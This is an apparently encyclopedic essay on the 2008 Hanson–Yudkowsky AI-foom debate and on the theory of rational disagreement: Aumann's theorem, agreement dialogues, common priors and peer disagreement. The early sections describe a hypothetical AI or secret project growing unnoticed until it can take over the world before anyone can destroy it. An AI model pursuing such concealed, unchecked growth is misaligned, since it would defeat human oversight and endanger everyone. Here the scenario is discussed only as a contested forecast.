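# Why informed experts keep disagreeing: the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on AI takeoff and the search for the true source of a dispute

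## The 2008 debate and the prediction in dispute

In the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, often called the AI-foom debate, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They debated in late 2008 on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI, improving itself inside one project, could well get through that period so fast that nobody else would catch up. He called such a takeoff "foom". Hanson thought this very unlikely and expected the gains to spread through the whole economy. After about fifty posts and a live rematch in 2011, neither had persuaded the other.

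Hanson and Yudkowsky knew the same history, reasoned with the same probability theory and plainly respected each other. Their dispute therefore lacked the usual causes of disagreement about the distant future, which are that one person knows less or cares less about being right. Both also believed that two rational people who find they disagree should not just accept it. Häggström (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, noticed how much effort both put into finding the source of their disagreement, and thought Yudkowsky was almost obsessed with its persistence.

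### The two men and the record

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had helped start the field of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He had also trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. By his own account, reposted at Midas Oracle, he began blogging at Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His main concern was "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals stay good for people however capable it becomes.

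Overcoming Bias was then a group blog about mistakes in human thinking. Babcock, PeerInfinity and Nesov say in *Overcoming Bias* that Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the blog until Yudkowsky and others left for the new site LessWrong in 2009.

The standard record of the argument is Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a free book from MIRI. Its main part holds 55 posts: 27 by Hanson, 25 by Yudkowsky and three by guests (two by Carl Shulman, one by James Miller). A short first round took place in June 2008. Yudkowsky, about to catch a plane, posted what he called a down payment on his views, and Hanson, also about to travel, answered the same day. The debate proper began on 12 November, when Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company that improves its own tools in secret until it can take over most industries. What would it take, he asked, to convince an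 investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance? By 7 December he was trying to wrap up, since the discussion had taken more time than he had. The last of the main posts, by Yudkowsky, bears the date 15 December. (One date in the book must be wrong. It puts Hanson's post "AI Go Foom" on 10 November, yet that post quotes another from 18 November.)

On 29 June 2011 the two debated in person for about ninety minutes at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an "intelligence explosion", the runaway process in which smarter machines design still smarter ones, would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson made little of his win, remarking in his report, *Hanson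 Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, that contrarians usually win such debates. It may be more telling that twenty fewer people took a side after the debate than before it. The motion was also milder than the 2008 claim, since a handful of leading firms could have made it true without any single AI taking over.

The book adds a transcript of that evening, a later technical report by Yudkowsky and a summary by Kaj Sotala. According to LessWrong, Sotala took on the summary in 2012 at Luke Muehlhauser's request. The exchange continued after the book. An index on the LessWrong Wiki, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, lists a 2014 post by Hanson, "I Still Don't Get Foom", and a new round in 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself the board game Go.

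### The claim

On 18 November 2008, Hanson wrote in a post called "Setting the Stage" that his largest disagreement with Yudkowsky seemed to be over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He put that chance at less than 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

The term "hand-coded" makes the prediction narrower than it may look. It sounds dated now that developers train AI systems on data, but in 2008 it distinguished an AI that programmers design from an emulation, or "em", a working software copy of a particular human brain. Hanson thought emulations would probably come first and Yudkowsky thought designed AI would, though Hanson called that disagreement modest. A world filling up with emulations would not fulfil the prediction, even though it would be just as strange as a world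 with a foom.

The dispute is mainly about the word "single." Hanson could easily imagine that AI as a whole might advance very quickly. His model of economic growth, based on his reading of history, led him to watch for a changeover sometime in the next century, lasting several years, to a world economy growing a hundred or a thousand times faster than today's. But he doubted that one project would keep the gains to itself. In the debate, "locality" means how far a takeoff's gains stay inside one project instead of spreading through the economy.

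"Suddenly" was harder to define. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's own definition, which set the timescale at "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" and required an AI able to quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades. Hanson had a similar picture. On 7 December he described Yudkowsky's scenario: within a few weeks, and largely by internal means, an AI grows from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world, with no stage at which others could see it and still destroy it. Three days later he guessed that this meant capability growing by more than twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week.

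Yudkowsky did not think twenty orders of magnitude in a week sounded right, except perhaps at the very end. He pictured some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it mastered nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule), and more after that. On 11 December he said that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. He reasoned that a week is short only for a human. A processor running at two billion steps a second completes about 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week and about 10<sup>17</sup> in two years, and on that scale he saw no great difference between the two periods.

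Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world would have a year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. The predicted timescale thus lengthened during the debate from weeks to possibly years, but the prediction that one project would leave everyone else behind did not change. Which man was right therefore depends at least as much on locality as on speed. Yudkowsky's more recent statements do not settle the matter. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, still predicts that AI of human-level generality will lead quickly to superintelligence, but many projects could in principle share a quick rise.

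Both percentages come from Hanson. In his reply, which the book prints under "Setting the Stage", Yudkowsky did not address the 10% figure and instead credited the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. Sotala's summary later dropped Hanson's "seems" and reported the 10% as Yudkowsky's own estimate. The figure is probably best read as a minimum, because Yudkowsky's own description of foom said that we are "likely" to see it, and few people would call a 10% chance likely.

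Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for a month over whether the scenario had a chance of one in a hundred or one in ten. In December, Hanson explained why the difference mattered to him. He approved of Yudkowsky's working on the problem and agreed that someone should, even if the chance was rather small. But he objected that if enough people overestimated the chance, the scenario would draw too much attention away from other scenarios that mattered. He similarly told the Jane Street audience that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right, and that they disagreed about how large it was.

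### The common ground

Before stating the difference, Hanson listed seven points on which he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree:

1. Machine intelligence would be a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk, and is well worth thinking about now.
2. There are two feasible ways to get it: direct coding, which would draw on a few big insights and many small ones, and the emulation of real human brains.
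3. It will more likely than not arrive within a century, although progress up to 2008 did not strongly suggest the next few decades.
4. Many people say silly things on the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to believe the opposite of what they say.
5. Mathematics and deep insights, especially about probability, can be powerful compared with fitting trends and drawing crude analogies.
6. Trends that have held over long stretches of history give some hint of what is to come, but only a weak one.
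7. Some people should be working out how to create "friendly" machine intelligences.

(Sotala's summary gives only six of these. It leaves out the one about silly things.)

This much agreement was unusual in 2008. Most people had no opinion on whether machines would match human minds within a century, and many who did thought the question foolish. A blogger at Econlib (2013), writing about the free e-book of the debate, sided with Hanson on how a superintelligence would arrive but was surprised that Hanson, like Yudkowsky, found superintelligence plausible at all.

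In the fifth and sixth points, Hanson, who relied on historical trends, granted that they are weak guides and that deep theoretical insight, which Yudkowsky claimed to offer, can beat them. Neither man defended his method as the only respectable one. They also agreed on matters far from AI. On 12 December, with the debate nearly over, both posted in favour of cryonics, the practice of freezing people whom doctors can no longer save, in the hope of reviving them later.

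### What they shared, and what they could not

Both men had access to the same published facts, the same history of life and human economies, and each other's arguments. They made some effort to check that they really shared this evidence. On 19 November, Yudkowsky posted a long account of the origin of life because he thought a disagreement about the past might be easier to resolve than one about the future. Hanson replied that he could not imagine Yudkowsky really thought Hanson disagreed with anything important in it.

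The two shared their arguments less completely. Hanson waited for Yudkowsky to lay out his case, got no response, and wrote a version of it himself. He asked whether it was close enough to be worth answering. Yudkowsky replied with a rather different version and apologised for having been rushed. Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky still suspected that Hanson had not read all of his posts explaining Friendly AI.

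More posts could not have conveyed everything behind each man's view. Hanson could tell readers that he had spent nine years in computer research, but he could not give them the sense of what is plausible that he gained from it. Yudkowsky had said in June that many beliefs he had not yet posted guided his choice of analogies. In November he wrote, more generally, that when two people keep disagreeing though both know they ought not to, it would be more surprising if the cause were an intuition that is easy to put into words. "Shared evidence" here therefore excludes training, working experience and unspoken intuition, all of which may be good grounds for a belief.

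### Updating by odds

Probability theory gives a rule for how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. It needs two quantities. The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before taking the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, where a probability of 10% becomes 1:9, one part for and nine parts against:

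new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The two figures from 2008 are closest if Hanson's is exactly 1% and Yudkowsky's is exactly 10%. Suppose a laboratory then demonstrates a program that rewrites itself and gets much better at rewriting itself, and both men think this result is eleven times as probable if the foom claim is true as if it is false. Hanson's odds would rise from 1:99 to 11:99, which is 1:9, or 10%, the same probability Yudkowsky had before the demonstration.

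Yudkowsky has seen the same evidence, and his odds go from 1:9 to 11:9, or 55%. Both have followed the rule and moved in the same direction, but Yudkowsky's odds are still eleven times Hanson's. That factor stays the same as long as they interpret each new piece of evidence the same way. Very strong evidence would make it unimportant, but none was available in 2008. A likelihood ratio of 10,000, for example, would put Hanson at about 99.0% and Yudkowsky at about 99.9%, a gap too small to debate at length.

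The example leaves out one kind of evidence, which is the other man's opinion. If Hanson thinks Yudkowsky reasons carefully, then the fact that Yudkowsky says 10% is evidence he should consider, and the same is true in reverse. A fact is common knowledge between two people when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Their disagreement was common knowledge because they argued under each other's posts, on the same public page, for weeks. It would not have been if each had only guessed the other's view in private.

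Yudkowsky told the audience at Jane Street that he found his continuing disagreement with Hanson embarrassing. Both men knew the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that two rational agents cannot have common knowledge of a disagreement. By that standard, Yudkowsky said, they should have agreed by now.

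## Why shared evidence should lead to agreement

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior cannot have common knowledge that they give the same claim different probabilities. He published the result "with some diffidence", because the mathematics is trivial once one has the right framework. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational Dialogues* that they could not believe the result when they came across the paper as students in 1977, and neither could their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow.

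The theorem assumes that the two people start from the same prior, meaning they would agree about everything if they had the same information. It also assumes that both are Bayesians, people who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, and that their present opinions are common knowledge between them.

Aumann allowed for the two people having seen different evidence. If they had seen the same evidence, they would agree without any theorem, since the same prior, the same rule and the same evidence must give the same number. He showed that different evidence does not justify a lasting difference either, once their opinions are common knowledge between them. Neither of them even has to know what kind of evidence the other has.

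### The proof

Aumann started from a list of all possible states of the world. A person's information divides the list into groups. She learns which group contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states within it. An event, such as "a foom happens", is the set of states in which it is true. Her probability for the event is the share of her group that lies inside the event, with each state weighted by its prior probability.

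Suppose Alice and Bob have common knowledge of each other's opinions. Then it is common knowledge between them that the truth lies in some set of states, C. C must consist of whole groups from Alice's division, because if it contained only part of a group, she could not always be sure that the truth lay in C. For the same reason, C must also consist of whole groups from Bob's division.

Suppose Alice's opinion is 30%. Since this is common knowledge, she must arrive at 30% in every one of her groups inside C; otherwise someone would have to allow that her opinion might be different. The event therefore fills 30% of each group, and so 30% of C. Bob's groups also add up to C, so by the same argument his opinion equals the event's share of C, which makes it the same as Alice's.

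In symbols, if Alice's groups inside C are C<sub>1</sub>, C<sub>2</sub> and so on, and q is her probability for event E, then P(E and C<sub>j</sub>) = q × P(C<sub>j</sub>) for each group. Adding these up gives P(E and C) = q × P(C).

Knowing each other's opinions is not enough to make the two agree. Aumann gave an example with four equally likely states, in which the event is {1,4} and the true state is 1. Alice can tell {1,2} from {3,4}, and Bob can tell {1,2,3} from {4}. Alice's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's number. But Bob cannot rule out state 3, where Alice would know only that the state was 3 or 4, and so would not know whether Bob's number was 1/3 or 1. Bob therefore does not know that Alice knows his opinion, and they can still disagree. If Bob and then Alice say their numbers aloud, Bob learns that the state is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2.

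### A conversation in four announcements

In 1982, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that two Bayesians with a common prior and a finite list of states will agree after a finite number of turns if they alternately announce their probabilities and each updates on what the other has just said. Each person's information divides the states into groups, and the person can't tell apart the states within a group. According to Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, the two need fewer steps to agree than the total number of groups in both divisions.

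One of Liang's examples has nine equally likely states. The event is {3,4} and the true state is 1. Alice's groups are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}. Bob's are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. Both know how the other's information is divided, but not which group the other has seen. In Liang's version the two speak at the same time. If they take turns, with Alice going first, the conversation runs as follows:

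| Announcement | States now ruled out in public | Effect on the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | None |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5, 6 | None |
| Alice: 1/3 | 4 | Bob moves from 1/2 to 1/3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | No more | None; they agree |

Alice has seen {1,2,3}, and one of those three states is in the event, so she says 1/3. She would also have said 1/3 if she had seen {4,5,6}, but she would have said 0 if she had seen {7,8,9}. Bob can therefore rule out 7, 8 and 9, but he already had, because he has seen {1,2,3,4}. Two of his four states are in the event, so he says 1/2. He would have said 0 if the state were 5 or 6, so Alice can rule out those two, but she already had as well.

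Alice and Bob have now exchanged opinions, but neither has learned anything about the state, and they still disagree. Then Alice repeats her 1/3. If she had seen {4,5,6}, she would have learned from Bob's answer that the state was 4, and would now say 1. Because her answer hasn't changed, Bob can infer that she saw {1,2,3}. He rules out state 4, which lowers his probability to 1/3, and they agree.

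They agree on 1/3 even though the event is false, because the theorem guarantees only that they will agree. They also don't always reach the estimate they would have reached by sharing their evidence. Another of Liang's examples amounts to two people who each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the coins match. Each says 1/2, and would have said so whichever way the coin fell, so they have common knowledge of agreement at once and can learn nothing more from each other's opinions. If they had told each other how their coins landed, they would have known the answer for certain. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) shows that agreement does bring accuracy in the opposite case, where one person's evidence is worth less the more the other already knows.

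### What a lasting difference points to

Under Aumann's premises, people with the same evidence cannot disagree, and people with different evidence cannot keep disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge. If a disagreement lasts, the two people may have started from different priors, or one may have evidence that has not reached the other, even indirectly through stated opinions. Otherwise, at least one of them reasons badly or believes that the other does.

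Aumann noticed that his result could count against the idea that rational people share a prior, since some people respect each other's opinions and still "disagree heartily". He did not think this was conclusive, because people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic biases, such as those the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had recently described.

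He also showed how a single exchange can fail to convey people's evidence. Alice and Bob want to know how likely a coin is to land heads, and they start out thinking every possible bias equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. Alice gets heads and moves to 2/3; Bob gets tails and moves to 1/3. When they compare numbers, each can infer the other's toss, and both settle on 1/2. If instead each has made four tosses, with three heads for Alice and one for Bob, and neither knows how many tosses the other had, their numbers are again 2/3 and 1/3. But Alice can't tell whether Bob's 1/3 reflects one toss or many, and she may be inclined to give her own tosses more weight, so they would need further rounds to agree.

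Hanson's years in computer research were like those private tosses, because Yudkowsky could not easily tell how much evidence supported the conclusions Hanson drew from them.

### Whether the conversation is too long

Hanson and Yudkowsky may have stopped too early. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two Bayesians can keep repeating two different probabilities for any given number of rounds and then suddenly agree. Their *Rational Dialogues* showed further that any finite sequence of stated probabilities, however erratic, could open a conversation between two perfectly rational people with a common prior, provided that whenever one claims certainty the other agrees at once. A month of posts without movement therefore doesn't by itself prove that either man was irrational.

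*The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two honest, rational people can reach approximate agreement in a surprisingly short conversation. Aaronson had guessed that the conversation would be absurdly long, which would have explained why such people disagree. For their estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. To come within 25 percentage points with a probability of 75%, they need at most 64. They don't have to state exact numbers. They can say only whether their estimates are "high", "low" or "medium" compared with what an uninformed onlooker would expect, though the bound then has a larger constant.

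Aaronson's proof uses a measure of how much information the two people have taken in. As a Bayesian learns more, her estimates tend to move towards 0 or 1, so the average of their squares, taken over all the ways things might have turned out, rises. He showed that each message raises this average by more than δε² as long as there is still a probability of at least δ that the two people's estimates differ by more than ε. The average can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages. Long conversations without agreement are still possible, but both people would have thought them unlikely beforehand.

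The bound is a weaker criticism of Hanson and Yudkowsky than it seems, because it concerns absolute differences. A gap between 1% and 10% is well within 25 percentage points, so by that standard the two agreed before they started. The same formula allows up to 40,000 messages for a 75% chance of coming within one percentage point. This is a ceiling, and a clever scheme can need far fewer messages in some cases, but Aaronson also constructed cases in which simply taking turns needs nearly 1/ε² messages. The measure of success also matters. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), the two people tell each other which action they expect to be best, and may have to exchange arbitrarily many bits before they agree, even in problems of low complexity.

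The calculations are harder than the conversation itself. Aaronson designed a procedure by which people with limited computing power could imitate the ideal conversation so well that no referee could tell the difference. The time it takes does not depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even for the loose standard of agreeing to within 25 points with 75% probability, that expression equals 262,144. Aaronson conceded that the procedure was not practical.

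Hanson had meanwhile found a test that applies before the conversation ends. Hanson (2002) proved in *Disagreement is unpredictable* that a Bayesian cannot publicly predict the direction in which another person with the same prior will differ from her. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a 5% chance, and Alice tells him she gives them 90%. In ordinary life, she might hope to move him to 10% or 15%. As a Bayesian, she should expect him to move to 90%, on average, because 90% is her best guess at where all the evidence leads, including whatever Bob knows.

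Hanson and Yudkowsky fail this test more clearly than they fail Aumann's. By December 2008, both men and any reader of the blog could have predicted that Yudkowsky's next estimate would be higher than Hanson's. Needing more time to reach agreement would not excuse such a predictable difference.

### Errors of reasoning

No one is a perfect Bayesian, and Aumann's theorem also depends on what people know about each other. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies assumptions that Aumann's proof uses without stating them. Besides having the same prior, Alice and Bob must have common knowledge of what that prior is and of the fact that both update on it correctly. It must also be common knowledge that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. Two perfect Bayesians with the same prior could therefore still disagree if each had some doubt about the other.

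Hanson asked what happens when the doubt is justified. In his 2003 paper *For Savvy Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?*, he considered people who would like to be Bayesians with a common prior but lack the computing power. These "Bayesian wannabes" make estimates that differ from the ideal ones by some error. They cannot calculate the error, but they can make sure that their estimates pass a few easy consistency tests.

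Hanson proved that if two such people agree that they pass these tests, and still agree to disagree about some question, they must also agree to disagree, about as strongly, about someone's average error. This error is averaged over all possible states of the world, so it is the same whichever state is true, and private evidence about the true state has no bearing on it. Their dispute therefore cannot rest only on one of them knowing facts the other lacks. They also disagree about who reasons badly, and in which direction.

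In the foom debate, this would mean that Hanson thought Yudkowsky's method tends to produce estimates that are too high, or Yudkowsky thought Hanson's produces estimates that are too low. Each might be right to discount the other's judgment somewhat, but more facts about computers or economic history would not directly settle whose method was biased.

### When unlimited data does not help

That leaves the common prior, which one could argue hardly matters. In the example of the self-improving program, both men read the evidence in the same way, so strong enough evidence would have made their starting points unimportant. The statistician Leonard Savage held in 1954 that a Bayesian who does not rule out the truth at the start will eventually learn it from informative signals, so two Bayesians with very different priors should end up agreeing.

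Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed how much agreement depends on people being sure what the evidence means. In one of their examples, simplified here to round numbers, Alice gives a claim a probability of 1/3 and Bob gives it 2/3. They watch the same endless series of tests, each positive or negative. Alice is almost certain that 70% of the results will be positive if the claim is true and 30% if it is false, give or take half a percentage point. Bob is almost certain that the figures are 72% and 28%, with the same margin. Both allow a tiny chance that the tests are worthless, in which case any given percentage of positive results is as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

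Suppose the results settle at 70% positive. Alice becomes nearly certain that the claim is true. Bob expected 72% or 28%, and with endless data, chance cannot explain the difference. He concludes that the tests are worthless and stays at 2/3. If the results settle at 72%, Bob becomes nearly certain and Alice stays at 1/3. If they settle at a percentage neither expected, both keep their priors. In every case, their probabilities end up at least 1/3 apart, even though they have seen the same unlimited data. Before seeing any of it, each is nearly sure of learning the truth and nearly sure that the other will not.

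People do reason as Bob does, and often sensibly, though his reaction may look perverse. Acemoglu and colleagues mention inspectors who look for traces of a secret nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors would consider residue at three sites damning, but if they found it in every building in the country, they would suspect their instruments.

After seeing enough results, the two people in the example make the same predictions about future ones, but they still cannot agree on what the results show about the claim. In the same way, Hanson and Yudkowsky could in principle have come to make the same forecasts about every benchmark and product launch and still have disagreed about whether a foom was coming.

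The general theorem has limits. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that in every standard model of learning, some arbitrarily small doubt about the signals destroys long-run agreement, but many kinds of small doubt do no harm. Under certain technical conditions, whether agreement survives depends on how probable people think very surprising frequencies are. It survives if those probabilities fall off as fast as in a normal distribution, and it can fail if they fall off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. Even when it fails, the two people may hold almost the same beliefs for a long time before they drift apart. No real dispute has endless data, but the mechanism carries over to real disputes. A person who finds a result too surprising revises his opinion of the evidence instead of the claim.

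### Whether rational people must share a prior

If data cannot reliably remove a difference in priors, it matters whether rational people can have different priors. The game theorist John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that they cannot. In his view, probabilities should differ only because information differs, so people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. Aumann's theorem and most economic models of people with different information assume this.

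In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) questioned why economists were so attached to the assumption that people share a common prior. In Savage's theory, each person has her own utilities, which measure how much she values each outcome, and her own probabilities. Economists accept that rational people can have different utilities, so why should probabilities be different? According to Acemoglu and colleagues, Faruk Gul questioned in 1998 whether a common prior makes sense when there was never an earlier stage, before anyone had any information, at which people could have held it. Aaronson reports that Aumann replied that one should ask whether the assumption is a useful idealisation, not whether it is true.

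One can argue informally for a common prior by tracing differences in priors back to their causes. Suppose Alice and Bob have different priors because they had different teachers. Then they had the same prior before they met those teachers, and what they have now are just opinions based on different experiences. The same reasoning applies to the influence of their friends and parents, which eventually leaves only their genes. But Alice might not have much faith in an opinion if she knew that with other genes she would hold the opposite one.

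Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, turned this into a proof. The question can't be posed in the usual models, because everyone's prior is fixed and known from the beginning. So Hanson imagined each person at an earlier point, before she knows which prior she or anyone else will receive. She has a "pre-prior", which gives probabilities to facts about the world and to the different ways priors might be assigned. Different people may have different pre-priors.

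He then added one requirement, which he called pre-rationality. When a person takes her pre-prior and updates it on the news of who received which prior, the result must be the prior she actually has:

pre-prior probability of E, given everyone's priors = her own prior probability of E

Everyone's priors appear on the left, but only her own appears on the right, so once she knows her own prior, the others give her no further information about E. Her own prior must be informative, though. She has to believe that she would have received a prior more favourable to E only in circumstances in which E really was more likely.

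Suppose Alice's prior gives E a probability of 10% and Bob's gives it 1%, and imagine that nature had swapped their priors. Pre-rationality requires Alice to say that E has a probability of 10% given the actual priors, and that it would have had a probability of 1% given the swapped ones. If she thinks the swap would not have changed how likely E was, then the two probabilities must be equal, so her prior for E could not have differed from Bob's.

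Hanson applied this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Suppose they attribute the disagreement to temperament, because one inherited a gene for optimism and the other did not. The same rules of inheritance apply to both, and the size of the universe does not affect who gets which gene. An astronomer who accepts this must think the universe would have been just as large if their genes had been swapped. By Hanson's argument, he cannot then rationally let his prior depend on those genes. To keep a different prior, he must believe that whatever produced his own tracked the truth better than whatever produced his colleague's. Hanson calls this an "origin dispute." The argument holds even though people learn about genetics only later in life, because the same proof works when everyone takes such background knowledge as given.

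The argument has had few readers. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson wrote that the paper was published after eight rejections and had been cited 17 times in twelve years.

The weak point of Hanson's argument is the pre-rationality condition. Hanson acknowledges that the earlier self's beliefs are counterfactual, and someone could reasonably ask why a self that never existed should constrain what she believes now. Aaronson, who knew an early version of the argument, raised roughly this objection. He agreed that Alice can work out what she would believe with Bob's prior, but he saw a "tremendous gap" between working that out and adopting the result. In his view, Alice's prior is part of what makes her who she is, and people do not start out as identical containers that experience then fills.

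Aaronson also doubted that anyone could say what the common prior is. If it came from shared human genes, he asked, why should an extraterrestrial not share it too, since a human and an extraterrestrial must each allow some chance of having turned out to be the other? If it came from mathematics, perhaps by favouring whatever a short computer program can describe, it would still depend on the choice of programming language. But he did not want to call every prior rational, since the word would then mean nothing, and he offered no rule for telling rational priors from irrational ones.

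Hanson did not quite show that rational people must share a prior, but he did show that someone who traces a disagreement to priors, and admits that hers came about by accident, needs a reason for keeping it. In the foom debate, the obvious candidate for the source of the differing priors is the choice of abstractions, since Hanson and Yudkowsky described history in terms that made different futures look normal. Unlike an inherited temperament, that choice can at least be argued over.

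### Whether disagreements are honest

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are disagreements honest?*, asked what these results imply about ordinary arguments. They thought most disagreement could come from random influences on people's beliefs and from each person's prior that he reasons better than others. Aaronson cites an old survey in which 94% of professors rated themselves above their average colleague. He notes that this is logically possible if a few colleagues are bad enough, but the professors would probably have said much the same about the median, which at most half of them could exceed.

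Such self-favouring priors are consistent. Someone who has one can hear every opposing opinion, update by the rules and still not change his mind. Cowen and Hanson object that people criticise others by standards of rationality that forbid anyone to favour his own judgment just because it is his, and then exempt themselves. Cowen and Hanson call typical disagreements dishonest in this sense, which does not require anyone to lie.

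The charge of dishonesty, which Hanson had publicly endorsed four years before the foom debate, is probably too strong. A person can fall short of a standard without noticing, and some people reason better than others about some subjects and have the record to prove it. Whether the charge holds therefore depends on what grounds a person has for trusting himself over the other side.

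## How far to trust an equally informed opponent

Yudkowsky discussed self-trust on 10 December 2008, near the end of the debate, in a post called "The Mechanics of Disagreement". He started from the premise that a careful reasoner's opinion is itself evidence, and worked out how strong that evidence is. If a well-built AI reports an 80% probability that a fair coin landed heads, it must have seen evidence favouring heads by 4:1, because otherwise it would have given a different number.

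### The coin example

Suppose Alice and Bob have separate evidence about how a fair coin landed. Alice says heads has a probability of 80%, or odds of 4:1. Bob listens and answers 25%, or 1:3. His answer reflects both his own evidence and the weight he gave hers, so Alice can't tell how strong his evidence is until she knows that weight.

| Bob counted Alice's evidence as | His own evidence must be | Alice, still trusting her 4:1, gets | Her new probability of heads |
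|---|---|---|---|
| 4:1 (in full) | 1:12 | 4:12 | 25% |
| 2:1 | 1:6 | 4:6 | 40% |
| 1:1 (not at all) | 1:3 | 4:3 | 57% |

If Bob fully trusted Alice, his own evidence was strong enough to turn 4:1 into 1:3, and she should accept his 25%. If he thought her evidence was worth only 2:1, weaker evidence of his own was enough to bring him to 25%, and her estimate should be 40%. If he ignored her, she should still think heads a little more likely than tails.

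Yudkowsky made an arithmetic error in the case where Bob counts the evidence as 2:1. He combined 2:1 with 1:6 to get odds of 2:6, and gave Alice's new probability as 57%. Odds of 2:6 are 25%, which is Bob's own answer, and 57% is correct only if Bob ignored her. The error doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's argument that Alice can take full account of Bob's opinion and still disagree with him, provided she thinks he undervalued hers.

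Alice should also ask whether Bob was right to discount her arguments. They may have felt like 40:1 evidence, which she had already cut to 4:1 to allow for her own mistakes. When Bob cuts them again, he is telling her that she did not cut enough. They now disagree about Alice's reliability as well as about the coin, and neither is in a good position to judge her reliability. Alice knows her own mind better than Bob does, but she also has more reason to overrate it. Yudkowsky thought that when two people trace a dispute back this far, it "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise". He expected that in practice they would mostly go on arguing about the original subject.

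### Three excuses for persisting

Yudkowsky listed three reasons a person might give for continuing to disagree:

- The other person's arguments are clearly flawed. No amount of trust in somebody could convince Yudkowsky that rocks fall upward.
- The other person is clearly not taking one's own arguments into account, while one has understood and absorbed theirs.
- The other person is clearly biased in how far they trust themselves, while one discounts one's own beliefs fairly.

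He then pointed out that creationists use all three against scientists. This was one reason he put "clearly" into each. He suggested that if a flaw isn't obvious even to onlookers, perhaps one shouldn't be confident of having found it.

Hanson replied that the excuses also depend on what Bob believes about Alice. If Bob knew that Alice would keep disagreeing only when one of the three clearly applied, he would take her persistence as proof that one did, and would back down. If he does not back down, he must think she might persist for worse reasons.

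Both men had grounds for the excuse that the other had misunderstood them. On 9 December Hanson published a sketch of Yudkowsky's outlook, and Yudkowsky replied that it did not represent his views "even poorly". The next day Hanson wrote that he did not yet understand Yudkowsky's argument from the brain sizes of chimpanzees and humans. An onlooker could easily confirm that each had trouble understanding the other's case, but would find it harder to tell who had more trouble.

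### The case for equal weight

In the coin example, Alice and Bob have different evidence, so each opinion adds information to the other. If both had independently reached 80%, their combined odds would be 16:1, or 94%. Philosophers usually discuss a purer case, in which two people judge the same evidence. Multiplying their odds would then count that evidence twice, but Alice can still use Bob's opinion to check whether she has misjudged the evidence.

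Philosophers call people who are about equally well informed and equally able to judge a question "epistemic peers". Gutting (1982) used the term for people alike in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues. Kelly (2006) adopted it and added that peers must also have seen the same evidence and arguments. Conciliatory views hold that someone who learns that a peer disagrees should often move towards the peer's opinion, while steadfast views hold that she may often keep her own.

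*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) uses a restaurant bill to make the conciliatory view plausible. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Alice does the sum in her head and gets $43 each, while Bob gets $45. They have done this many times and usually agree, and when they don't, Bob is right as often as Alice. Neither is especially tired or has drunk more than the other, and both feel as sure as usual. Christensen thinks Alice should now regard the two figures as about equally likely.

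The strictest conciliatory position is the equal weight view, which Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defended with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Before working on a question, Alice thinks that if she and Bob come to disagree, each is equally likely to be right.
2. They do disagree, and she learns nothing else that bears on which of them is more reliable.
3. The bare fact that they disagree is no evidence that she is the better judge.
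4. So she should still think that each is equally likely to be right.

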